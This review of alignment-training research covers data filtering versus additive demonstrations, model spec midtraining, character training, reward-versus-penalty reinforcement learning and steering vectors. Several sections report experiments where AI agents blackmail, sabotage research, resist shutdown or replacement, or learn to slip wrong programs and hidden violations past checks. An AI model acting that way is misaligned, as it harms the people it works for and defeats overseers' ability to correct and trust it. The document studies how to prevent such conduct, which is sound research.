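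Raising the probability of the kept answers therefore has $(1-a)/a$ times the expected effect of lowering the probability of the discarded ones. If the model misbehaved in 22 percent of the training scenarios, as it did in the tests, that factor is 0.28. The equivalence is exact only at the start of training. The dataset thus acts as a weak penalty on misconduct, and the model's prior determines what behavior replaces it.

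The extra system prompt changes this by producing answers that the model would seldom write without it, so imitating them moves probability toward a specific kind of response. The advice to users and the documents about Claude's values also bring in material from outside the model's ordinary output, so they are fully additive.

This explains why the first dataset was weak, but not why ethical reasoning in particular should help. If 78 percent of answers pass the filter, learning that an answer passed provides only 0.36 bits of information. An answer that the unprompted model would almost never write provides far more. We would therefore expect the fall from 15 to 3 percent if reasons are especially effective, but also if the better dataset just contained more information.

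### Advice to people instead of action by the model

In the most efficient dataset, a user asks the assistant for advice in a situation where they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defenses act more freely without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, suggests different rules for reversible and irreversible measures, and leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid.

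The model trained on this dataset did as well on the honeypots as one trained on a dataset 28 times larger made of near-copies of the honeypots, and it probably generalized better. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misconduct. Training on scenarios like the honeypots had not reduced misconduct on such tests.

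Claude drafted each answer under a system prompt that encouraged it to follow Claude's constitution, and a new instance then rewrote the draft using the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, the rate of harmful actions was 19 percent, hardly better than with no extra training. Leaving out the step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2 percent.

The 19 percent figure doesn't fit easily with the simple claim that explaining reasons is what works, because the unrevised drafts were also advice written under a prompt about the constitution and presumably gave reasons too. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the answers. Perhaps the drafts were close to what the model would have written anyway, so it could learn little from them.

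### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5

Among its released models, Anthropic trained only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on the near-copies of the honeypots. For Claude Opus 4.5, it relied on the broader methods, including documents about the constitution and demonstrations of good reasoning. Opus 4.5 still had a misbehavior rate of zero on the same family of tests, and it misbehaved much less often than Sonnet 4.5 in situations far from the training scenarios.

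Kutasov and colleagues describe this difference without giving rates. *AM-Bench* (2026), a collection of tests for misconduct by AI agents, reports rates for a related pair of models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in about 7 percent of cases, and the later Sonnet 4.6 in 0.2 percent. In most of the cases where Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved, its response recognized that the opportunity was improper, so its main problem was taking the opportunity anyway.

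The comparison of released models can't isolate the effect of the datasets, because Opus and Sonnet are different models and Anthropic also changed its reinforcement learning environments and rewards between releases. The experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence because their models had the same starting point.

### The constitution and stories about AI

The researchers also trained base models on synthetic documents, such as blog posts, podcast transcripts and papers, that discuss Claude's constitution or describe an AI acting in line with it. They mixed in fictional stories and then fine-tuned on generic chats. A large set of these documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. These figures aren't comparable with the 22 percent above, because they cover only blackmail and come from models with much less safety training.

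One test supports the idea that a model falls back on its prior where safety training has gaps. Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often in a research sabotage scenario when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Its safety training seems to have tied good conduct partly to the character called Claude, leaving older expectations about AI in place for other characters.

Stories can show why a character acts as it does by narrating its thoughts. The researchers generated about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) in which an AI sets boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations. Adding the stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and other honeypot failures by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have worked.

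How much a model learns from a story may depend partly on how closely the character resembles the assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models trained on equal numbers of stories about two types of character, each with its own harmless habit. In one pair, a helpful character talks about bees and a dismissive one talks about crows. In every pair, the assistant picked up the habit of the more assistant-like character at a higher rate. The researchers also swapped the habits to account for one being easier to learn. This suggests that a story about a virtuous hero who is very unlike the assistant would do less good.

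The format of the training data also mattered. Kutasov and colleagues converted their documents into chats in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant answers with the same information. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution more accurately and made up less about it than models trained on the chats, though the gap was smaller on open-ended questions about values. After training, the beliefs that models reported as Claude's still differed from those they reported as their own, even in Opus 4.5.

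### Limits of the study

The honeypots cover a few situations, so a score of zero on them doesn't rule out misconduct elsewhere. Most of the experiments used models of the Sonnet and Haiku classes, with Anthropic's own data and constitution, and there is no systematic evidence on how the methods scale. OpenAI found no clear gain on agent tests from training on a different set of documents about aligned AI. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in an environment that rewards cheating.

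The study doesn't directly compare adding with penalizing, either. None of the datasets in the table contains a penalty on harmful actions, and the researchers never tested a strong penalty developed as carefully as the advice. They also revised the additive data many times, which makes it even harder to compare fairly with simple filtering.

### A small test of whether reasons matter

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the role of reasons with a behavior that has no moral content. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to put the final answers to mathematics problems in a box, and then asked it questions on other subjects. After training on examples alone, it boxed 10.3 percent of its answers. When every training answer began with a sentence stating that the assistant always boxes its final answer, the rate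 was 94.5 percent.

The model did just as well when the researchers excluded the boxed answers from the loss, so that it learned directly only from the rest of the text. In that version, the model must have learned much of the behavior from the stated policy. But a neutral sentence stating only that the question came from a larger set of problems also raised the rate to 62.5 percent. Other filler sentences gave rates between 21.5 and 62.5 percent. The researchers have no explanation for this. These results suggest that a study comparing answers with and without reasons should also include answers with irrelevant text of similar length. Otherwise, it may overstate the effect of the reasons.

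Two further experiments tried to instill concern for animals and resistance to being shut down. Fine-tuning on answers that gave explicit reasons for the trait produced stronger behavior than fine-tuning on answers that made similar recommendations for ordinary practical reasons. Resistance to shutdown is undesirable, so reasons appear to strengthen whatever behavior they support. Reasons written by a stronger model, GPT-4.1, produced stronger traits than reasons written by the model itself, but also caused a larger drop in its scores on difficult science questions.

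### Model spec midtraining

A model spec is a developer's document describing how a model should behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing such a spec before fine-tuning them on demonstrations. They were concerned that demonstrations are usually consistent with several motives, so a model may learn the right action for the wrong reason.

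In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences. One copy's documents attributed them to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for things associated with America. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on identical chats expressing those preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterward, the model trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the model trained on the America documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since the chats were the same, the difference can only have come from the documents.

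The more serious test used scenarios in which an AI agent handling a company's email learns that it may be replaced and has the chance to prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The spec for this experiment discussed self-preservation directly, explaining how fear of termination can distort judgment and drawing on Buddhist ideas of impermanence to encourage calm about the model's end. The fine-tuning data consisted of single exchanges with a user, without tools or long documents.

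| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before either kind of training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The middle row is the baseline modeled on deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason explicitly about a written spec before it answers. Neither the documents alone nor the demonstrations alone came close to the results of combining them. The documents also reduced the number of demonstrations needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on the model and whether the demonstrations included reasoning.

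The advantage over the baseline was much smaller in Qwen3, and it disappeared with enough data. With up to 80,000 demonstrations, both the version with written reasoning and the version with documents approached zero misconduct. The scenarios were unfamiliar in form, but the spec addressed the motives they test, so the results are not evidence that general good values will cover a failure nobody thought of. According to a reply on the researchers' behalf in the discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining* on the forum LessWrong, they used models that had already had instruction training for these scenarios. The method normally starts from a base model.

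Li and colleagues also compared three specs built around the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one also explained the values behind each rule, and one added enough subrules to match the length of the version with values. Both additions reduced misconduct and made models less likely to reinterpret their own safety rules to justify a harmful act. Qwen2.5 did this in 20 percent of cases with rules alone, 12 percent with subrules and 2 percent with values. For Qwen3, the figures were 6, 2 and 0 percent. Explaining the values helped more than adding subrules on this measure, but the improvement from subrules shows that part of the benefit comes from saying more about what the rules require.

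### What later work found about the method

De la Fuente and Conmy examined the Qwen3 models that Li and colleagues released and found a loss of capability that the original study had not measured. They traced it to fine-tuning on answers written by Claude. When they repeated the fine-tuning with some of Qwen's own answers to unrelated questions mixed in, the model regained most of the lost capability and still rarely misbehaved. Training on Qwen's answers only afterwards also restored capability, but it made the model's behavior worse.

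When the released models were trained further on harmless data, the model trained on demonstrations alone had lost 88 percent of its improvement at the worst point, and the model also trained on the documents had lost 39 percent. The documents seem to have made the improvement more durable, though each figure comes from a single training run.

A second test by Baines and colleagues had a less favorable result. They invented a programming language, Python 4, trained models on documents about its rules, and then fine-tuned them on examples that used four of the rules. Models of every size tested followed the other four rules less and less as fine-tuning went on. This test is harder than the one with the spec because syntax rules share no purpose that would let a model infer the ones it hasn't practiced.

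Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes adapting both Anthropic methods to Gemini 3 Flash. Training on demonstrations of good advice improved results on all four safety evaluations, each of which differed from the training data in an important way. Training on documents improved results on most of them, but only after weeks of failed attempts, some of which badly damaged the model's abilities. Early versions of the model could list the intended values but did not yet reliably act on them.

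The same team tried preference pairs in place of demonstrations. Ordinary DPO mostly lowered the probability of the rejected answers without raising that of the good ones, as the theory of squeezing predicts. A bounded version of DPO avoided this and was sometimes marginally better than demonstrations, but it was harder to keep stable, and the team decided it wasn't worth using. This is one of the few direct comparisons of the two methods in this literature, and the result was close to a tie.

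### How character training works

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of character training in *Open Character Training*. They used a three-step method with three small open models and 11 personas, including sarcastic, loving and malicious ones.

1. The developer writes a constitution of about ten statements in the first person, such as a statement that the assistant finds thoughtful ways to bring humor into serious topics.
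2. A stronger model answers many prompts with the constitution in view, while the model in training answers them without it. DPO then treats the stronger model's answers as chosen and the other answers as rejected. An extra term in the loss raises the probability of the chosen answers directly, which guards against the failure that the Gemini team met.
3. The model writes about itself. It produces 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself, and then trains on this text. The aim is to fill in details of the character that the constitution leaves out.

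To test how deep the change went, the researchers told each model to drop any role-play and respond as its real self. A separate classifier tried to identify the persona from the answer. Models given a persona only through a system prompt often reverted to a generic assistant. Activation steering preserved the persona much better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Character training gave the highest average across the models.

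A language model also judged which of two answers was more coherent. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the character-trained model won.

| Compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system prompt | 89 | 93 | 57 |
| Activation steering | 78 | 94 | 82 |
| Character training without step 3 | 77 | 75 | 88 |

The constitutions describe only wanted traits, yet the training also suppressed their opposites. The researchers had the models choose between pairs drawn from about 150 traits and used the choices to rate each trait. The loving constitution raised the ratings of gentler traits and lowered those of traits like arrogance. Maiya and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned the spirit of the constitution. The penalty that step 2 puts on the model's ordinary answers could also explain the suppression. Step 3 uses only positive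 examples, so its effect is better evidence for adding desired behavior. In a test where the original model wrote the first answer and the trained model had to continue, step 3 raised the classifier's score from 0.79 to 0.95 in Llama, from 0.66 to 0.86 in Qwen and from 0.84 to 0.95 in Gemma.

General abilities changed little under the benevolent personas, apart from a drop of about 7 points for Qwen on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. All three models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and other language models served as judges. The tests measured manner, such as tone and choice of traits, so they are not evidence that a character-trained agent would turn down a chance to blackmail someone.

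### Character against demonstrations

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared character training with demonstrations and preference pairs on the same target, a specific degree of caution about money. The utility function $u(x) = -e^{-0.01x}$, for a gain of $x$ dollars, defined that degree of caution. An agent with this function values a 50 percent chance of $100 at about $38, so it should take a certain $40 instead. But it should turn down a certain $5 for a 75 percent chance of $600.

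In character training, a model answered open-ended questions about uncertain decisions and was trained to match the probabilities from a copy of itself that had the constitution in its prompt. The competing methods used training data in the same format as the benchmark, either 1,000 worked answers or 600 preference pairs.

Character training was competitive on the benchmark, even though its training data never used the benchmark's format. When the researchers changed the format, for example by hiding the choice inside a larger task or replacing the numbers with words, the results depended on the model family. The best character-trained versions of two Qwen models chose correctly 90 and 95 percent of the time, against 46 to 57 percent for the competing methods. In two Gemma models, the competing methods did as well or better. The Qwen figures somewhat overstate how well character training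 works, because they come from the best of 12 constitutions.

In all four models, describing an identity ("I am risk-averse") worked better than describing a procedure for risky decisions. Adding worked examples to the constitution usually made the results worse. The training also made the largest Gemma model too cautious on every question near the intended threshold, and it unintentionally strengthened all four models' preference for immediate rewards.

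### When good examples teach the wrong behavior

A demonstration shows what to do in one situation, and the model has to infer where else it applies. The Gemini team trained a model on examples of asking for clarification when a request was unclear. The model began asking all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable, but together they taught the model to always ask.

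Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, deliberately produced more harmful cases. They fine-tuned four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples of behavior that is acceptable in its own setting. In one dataset, the assistant recommends choosing animals by sex for breeding, and in another, it recommends keeping and sharing research data. The researchers removed the few examples that a judge considered misaligned, so a filter for bad answers would have found nothing to delete.

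The behavior spread to settings where it does harm. On questions about the treatment of men and women, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4 percent to 29.2–51.1 percent. On questions about users' private data, it rose from at most 2.4 percent to 11.9–31.2 percent. A third dataset, on dangerous acts by animals and soldiers, had a smaller effect on advice about physical safety, particularly in the Llama models, which already gave a lot of bad advice.

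General safety tests detected almost none of the damage, because it was confined to the related subject. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably help. On the privacy task, however, 50 examples of good answers about private data returned the rate to its level before fine-tuning. Good examples in the prompt also worked in nearly every case, while a general instruction to pay attention to context had mixed results. A developer can therefore repair the damage by adding the right examples, but has to know which subject needs them.

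The researchers traced the effect to the models' activations. A question about choosing job applicants by sex is structured like one about choosing animals by sex, and the original models represented the two similarly. Fine-tuning on the animal questions therefore shifted the representations of both. When the researchers applied the same shift to a model that had not been fine-tuned, it also gave misaligned answers. When they made the two kinds of question less similar during fine-tuning, misconduct fell in most cases.

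Bakman and colleagues wrote their test questions to closely resemble the training questions, which exaggerates the effect. Rewording the questions reduced the effect but didn't remove it. They also found a milder version of it in Dolly, an existing public dataset. They picked out 391 harmless examples in which the model chooses among options, such as which vehicle to avoid if one doesn't want a flat tire. Models trained on these gave more unfair answers about groups of people than models trained on 391 random examples from Dolly.

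## Experiments with rewards and penalties

Reinforcement learning allows a more direct comparison than fine-tuning does. An automatic check marks each of a model's answers right or wrong, so a developer can train one copy of the model only on rewards for right answers and another only on penalties for wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues did this with mathematics, and penalties alone worked about as well as the standard methods. Penalties have failed badly in other experiments, including one meant to strengthen refusals.

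### Rewards alone and penalties alone

Zhu and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. Each model wrote eight answers to each problem. The rewards-only version learned only from the correct answers, and the penalties-only version learned only from the incorrect ones. The researchers also tried two standard methods that use both kinds of answer. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict how well the model should do. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares each answer's score with the average for that problem.

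They measured Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If the model makes $n$ attempts at a problem and $c$ of them are correct, the estimate for that problem is

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

The subtracted term is the chance that $k$ attempts, drawn at random from the $n$, are all wrong. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts gets 0.4 percent at Pass@1, 25 percent at Pass@64 and 100 percent at Pass@256. Pass@1 therefore measures reliability, while Pass@256 measures whether the model can find the answer at all.

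The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent. AIME 2025 and AMC23 are sets of competition problems.

| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 | AMC23, Pass@1 | AMC23, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
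| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Penalties, plus rewards at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

On the first attempt, the trained versions' scores differed by only a few points. With 256 attempts, the rewards-only version did worse than the untrained model on all three tests, and on MATH it was already behind at four attempts. The penalties-only version never fell below the untrained model, and on MATH it beat PPO and GRPO with four or more attempts. The MATH results are the most reliable, because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gap between 46.7 and 53.3 percent is two problems.

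The versions also differed in entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. Penalties alone kept entropy close to its original level, while rewards alone reduced it quickly. PPO and GRPO fell in between.

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in its non-thinking mode, in which it answers without first writing out long reasoning. With penalties alone, the model reached 94.0 percent at Pass@1 on MATH, about the same as with GRPO (93.9) and close to its score in thinking mode before this training (94.5). Rewards alone brought no improvement and made the MATH results worse. The penalties seem to have drawn out an ability the model already had, as theory predicts for a method that redistributes probability according to the model's prior.

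The researchers acknowledge that they used only Qwen models, which are known for strong mathematical priors, and that the penalties-only version got worse when training continued for hundreds of steps. Adding rewards at a tenth of the weight prevented the decline.

### Why the results differ at all

In theory, the two versions should learn the same thing, because rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones have the same expected effect while a model trains on its own current answers. But random sampling can make their results differ. Suppose a model solves a problem by two correct methods, each with probability 0.5, and never gets it wrong. Penalties then have no effect, because there are no wrong answers. A reward reinforces whichever method the model happens to use, and one step of size 1 raises that method's probability from 0.50 to 0.73. The model then uses that method more often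 and is rewarded for it more often. Neither method is favored on average, but any single training run drifts toward one of them, so rewards can narrow the range of a model's answers even when it makes no mistakes.

This would explain why the versions differ so much in diversity even though their first-attempt performance is similar. If so, the gap should also depend on training details, such as the number of answers per problem and how many updates the developer makes before collecting new answers.

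### Later tests of the same split

*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with three models, and its results on diversity agree with the earlier ones. Rewards alone lowered entropy and shortened the answers, while penalties alone kept entropy high and made the answers longer. The models trained only with penalties also produced the most word sequences that hadn't appeared earlier in training.

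The two studies found different effects on performance. Tang and colleagues compared rewards alone and penalties alone with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses both. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which both studies used, each method raised the training score by less than DAPO did, and penalties alone matched but did not beat DAPO at Pass@32. A second model had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger one, and training it with only rewards or only penalties made it worse. The third model, Qwen3-8B-Base, had only been pretrained. Rewards alone taught it to guess answers without reasoning, and penalties alone eventually made it write garbled characters.

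The training setup may account for some of the disagreement. Tang and colleagues trained for 300 steps, long enough for the decline the earlier study had warned about to appear. They also made 16 updates from each batch of answers, while Zhu and colleagues made 4. By the last of the 16 updates, the model was learning from answers an older version of itself had written, and the theoretical equivalence no longer applied. Neither study tested this explanation.

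Both studies support using rewards and penalties together, with more weight on the penalties. Among the ratios Tang and colleagues tried, giving rewards half the weight of penalties worked best. The earlier recipe, with rewards at a tenth of the weight, beat GRPO by 2.0 to 2.8 points on average across their three models. Tang and colleagues gained another 2.5 to 3.4 points by strengthening the rewards on improbable tokens and the penalties on probable ones early in training. When they instead strengthened the penalties on already improbable tokens, entropy fell, as expected from the squeezing effect.

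*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) studied a case where rewards are unreliable. Programming problems often come with a few public tests. A program that fails one is certainly wrong, but a program that passes them all may still be wrong. On the CodeContests benchmark, 21 percent of the Qwen3-4B programs that passed the public tests failed the full set. On the TACO benchmark, 65 percent did.

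The method penalizes failing programs and never rewards passing ones. The penalty is the bounded loss from negative preference optimization, multiplied by the share of the model's attempts at that problem that passed. If every attempt failed, the penalty is zero, because nothing indicates which programs should gain the probability that the failing ones lose. The table gives the percentage of CodeContests problems that Qwen3-4B solved, judged by the full tests.

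| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
| Penalties, plus rewards at a tenth of the weight | 22.4 | 47.6 | 63.6 |
| Scaled penalties only | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 |

With 512 attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved 122 of the 239 problems. The model with scaled penalties solved 120 of those and 40 others. This result is stronger than the one in mathematics, where penalties mostly preserved what the model could already do. Xu and colleagues trained and tested on the same problems, although they never used the hidden tests in training. The model with scaled penalties also did better on three other programming benchmarks, where its average Pass@16 was 29.5 percent, compared with 23.3 percent for GRPO and 23.7 percent for the untrained model.

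After training on TACO, the model averaged 41.4 percent at Pass@16 on three other benchmarks with scaled penalties and 38.7 percent with plain penalties only, compared with 32.8 percent for the untrained model. But the scaled penalties hardly improved the first-attempt score, and they slightly lowered it on LiveCodeBench, another programming test. The method also penalized few wrong answers when the check missed most errors. On a mathematics benchmark, the model checked its own answers and caught only 9 to 13 percent of the wrong ones, and the method did about as well as GRPO. Long runs remained unstable, so the researchers evaluated the last version saved before entropy went out of control.

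*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a proof that some tradeoff is unavoidable in reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards (RLVR). In its simplified model, problems share a set of strategies. Once those strategies specialize, any update that raises the average Pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem. If success rates fall on the hardest problems, the untrained model overtakes the trained one on Pass@$k$ at high $k$. The good results for penalties are compatible with this proof, because the losses may fall on problems that a model still solves within a few hundred attempts.

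### Training that weakened refusals

Razin and colleagues found a much worse outcome in 2024. They had two small chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, write two answers to each prompt in a set of unsafe prompts. They marked refusals as better than compliance and trained each model on its own pairs with DPO. They wanted only to make the models refuse more, but the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama, with similar drops on new prompts.

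The cause was likelihood displacement, in which even the preferred answers become less probable, as also happened when DPO was used on Pythia-410M. Both models already refused most of the time, so for over 70 percent of the prompts both answers in the pair were refusals, and DPO penalized one refusal to promote the other. In a one-word version of the experiment, the researchers trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

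Because a penalty on one answer also lowers others that the model represents similarly, they score the risk for each pair as

$$\text{CHES} = H^{+}\!\cdot H^{-} - \lVert H^{+} \rVert^2$$

where $H^{+}$ and $H^{-}$ are the sums of the model's final-layer activations over the tokens of the preferred and the rejected answer. Pairs with high scores caused the most displacement. Training on only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest scores (adjusted for length) made the models refuse more often. Adding a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer also prevented the decline, but increased refusals less. Filtering wastes most of the data, however, and the problem returned when the researchers kept more than about 15 percent of it.

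A third remedy was to use pairs of answers that other models had written and people had labeled. Training on these pairs made the preferred answers more probable. This complicates the idea that penalties fail mainly when the penalized answers come from outside the model. Here the model itself had written the pairs that did harm, although it wrote them before training began. The pairs that did no harm came from other models, but the two answers in each pair were clearly different.

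### The same problem in group-based training

In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found a milder form of the problem in GRPO, even though GRPO collects new answers throughout training. They call it lazy likelihood displacement. They made a single GRPO update on one question, measured how much the probability of the correct answers changed, and reset the model before the next question. On many questions, the correct answers gained very little probability or became less probable. Without the penalties, the gains were often several times larger.

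The questions with the smallest gains tended to have wrong responses that were nearly right. One response in the study correctly sets out to count the odd primes below 30 but leaves out 29 and gets eight instead of nine. GRPO penalizes every token of such a response equally, including the correct steps that also appear in correct responses.

Removing the penalties still made the model less accurate. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 41.1 percent on five mathematics benchmarks with GRPO and 39.8 percent with rewards only, so making particular correct answers more probable does not necessarily make a model more accurate. Deng and colleagues dropped or reduced the penalty only on the tokens of a wrong answer that most resemble correct ones. This raised the average to 41.9 percent and the averages of three other models by 0.9 to 2.4 points. These gains are small, and most of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's gain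 comes from solving one more problem on a 30-problem test. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* likewise concludes that developers should keep negative examples but weight them token by token.

The effect can be much worse in models that use search tools. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes GRPO runs in which correct responses lost probability faster and faster until training collapsed. The paper traces this to improbable wrong responses that resemble the right ones.

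### What separates success from failure

How well penalties work seems to depend most on the model's prior. They worked best on Qwen3-4B, which could already solve nearly all the MATH problems in its other mode, and worst on Qwen3-8B-Base, which had only been pretrained. The scaled penalties also depend on the prior for each problem, since they have no effect on problems where the model never produces a passing answer.

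Training on comparisons between responses doesn't remove this dependence on the prior. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, analyze DPO in a simplified setting where training on one response doesn't affect the others. There, a response becomes more probable if it wins more of its comparisons than the model currently predicts. A response that never appears in the data gets no signal, however good it is. Kim and colleagues recommend collecting new responses after each round of training and including more good ones, and the second recommendation is an additive intervention.

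Drawing the penalized answers from the current model helps because the penalties stop when the model stops making the mistakes. But the lazy displacement in GRPO shows that this isn't enough when right and wrong answers share most of their content.

The number of acceptable answers matters because the methods assign penalties differently. A mathematical check scores each answer separately and so rarely penalizes a good one, whereas a preference pair always penalizes one answer, even when both are fine. There are many acceptable ways to refuse an unsafe request, so if a model already refuses well, preference pairs will often penalize a good refusal.

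Penalties can also work poorly when there are many unacceptable answers. *ANCORA* (2026) considers tasks where almost every possible output is invalid. If only one of sixteen attempts is valid, the whole penalty falls on the other fifteen, although the ideal update would spread it across every possible failure. The model then learns to avoid the failures it has tried, but not invalid outputs in general. Mathematics problems also have endless wrong answers, but a capable model is likely to give only a few of them. How well penalties work therefore probably depends more on how many different mistakes the model is likely to make than on how many are possible.

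### How far the mathematics results apply to conduct

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, which makes sense when someone can check the answers and keep the right one. A measure of conduct should instead count a single act of blackmail as a failure, however many other runs went well. A model that misbehaves in 1 percent of runs has a 92 percent chance of doing so at least once in 256 runs. Penalties preserve a wide range of answers, which is their main advantage in mathematics but could be a disadvantage for conduct.

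Pass@1 is more relevant to conduct, and training with rewards alone and with penalties alone produced nearly the same score on it. Consistency is more relevant still, and Zhu and colleagues tracked it as the share of training problems for which all eight answers were correct. That share was highest with rewards alone and lowest with penalties alone.

The programming results are more encouraging for penalties, because checks on conduct, like program tests, are usually one-sided. A reviewer who finds a lie knows the answer is bad, but one who finds nothing can't be sure it is good. GRPO raised the share of passing CodeContests programs that were wrong, while the scaled penalties lowered it from 20.7 to 16.6 percent. Rewards had apparently taught the model to get wrong programs past the tests. Penalties might also teach a model to get past checks where it can hide a violation, which is a known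 danger of penalizing its written reasoning.

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) directly tested how one-sided training affects a model's behavior in *Negating Negatives*. They trained Alpaca-7B, an early chat model, on about 14,000 pairs of answers that people had labeled for safety. A separate model then scored Alpaca-7B's answers for harmfulness, with lower scores meaning less harmful answers.

| Training | Harmfulness |
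|---|---|
| None | 1.36 |
| Rejected answers only, plain gradient ascent | 1.21 |
| Preferred answers only, imitation | −0.35 |
| Rejected answers only, bounded penalty | −0.91 |
| Both, ordinary DPO | −1.02 |
| Rejected answers, contrasted with the model's own answers | −4.27 |

A bounded penalty on bad answers reduced harm more than imitating the preferred answers did, and nearly as much as doing both, partly because the preferred answers were poor and some were toxic. This supports Cheng's argument that people identify faults more reliably than they identify good answers.

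The last row is Duan and colleagues' own method, which they describe as alignment from negative examples alone. It raises the probability of several of the model's own answers while lowering that of the rejected one. But the model wrote many of those answers under instructions to behave morally, and without the instructions the score was only 1.09. Most of the improvement therefore depended on a description of the desired behavior. In a further test on Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, they used GPT-4o to select better answers to reinforce. The harmfulness score hardly changed, from −15.13 to −15.35, but the helpfulness score rose from −2.16 to 0.78.

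## Experiments that add or subtract a direction inside the model

Researchers have to train a separate model for each condition to compare rewards with penalties. Steering allows a closer comparison because a researcher can add a vector to a model's activations, then subtract the same vector from the same model's activations. The effect is immediate and disappears when the steering stops, so nothing carries over from one test to the next. But most steering experiments have tested only addition or only subtraction, usually addition.

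### Three operations on one vector

Researchers usually build a steering vector from two contrasting sets of answers. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) does this for six traits, including evil, sycophancy and humor. For each trait, the researchers wrote five system prompts that ask for the trait and five contrasting ones. The model answered 20 questions under each prompt, for 200 answers per trait. The vector is the difference between the two sets' average activations.

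Many of the contrasting prompts labeled neutral describe the opposite trait. The neutral prompts for "evil" specify kindness and ethical advice, and those for "passionate" specify a cool, detached voice. Subtracting a vector computed from such prompts therefore partly adds the opposite trait.

A developer can apply a vector $v$ to an activation $x$ in three ways, where $\alpha$ is a positive strength:

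$$\text{add: } x \leftarrow x + \alpha v \qquad \text{subtract: } x \leftarrow x - \alpha v \qquad \text{project out: } x \leftarrow x - \frac{x \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

Projection measures how far the activation extends along the direction and removes exactly that much. Suppose activations have only two coordinates. The first runs from harshness (negative) to flattery (positive), and the second represents everything else. With $v = (2, 0)$ and $\alpha = 1$, the operations change the activations for two flattering answers as follows.

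| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Add | (5, 1) | (3, 2) |
| Subtract | (1, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Project out | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |

Subtraction moves both answers by the same amount, so A is still flattering while B has become harsh. Raising the strength to 1.5 would bring A to zero but push B to −2. Projection brings both to zero, because it removes 1.5 times $v$ from A and only 0.5 times $v$ from B.

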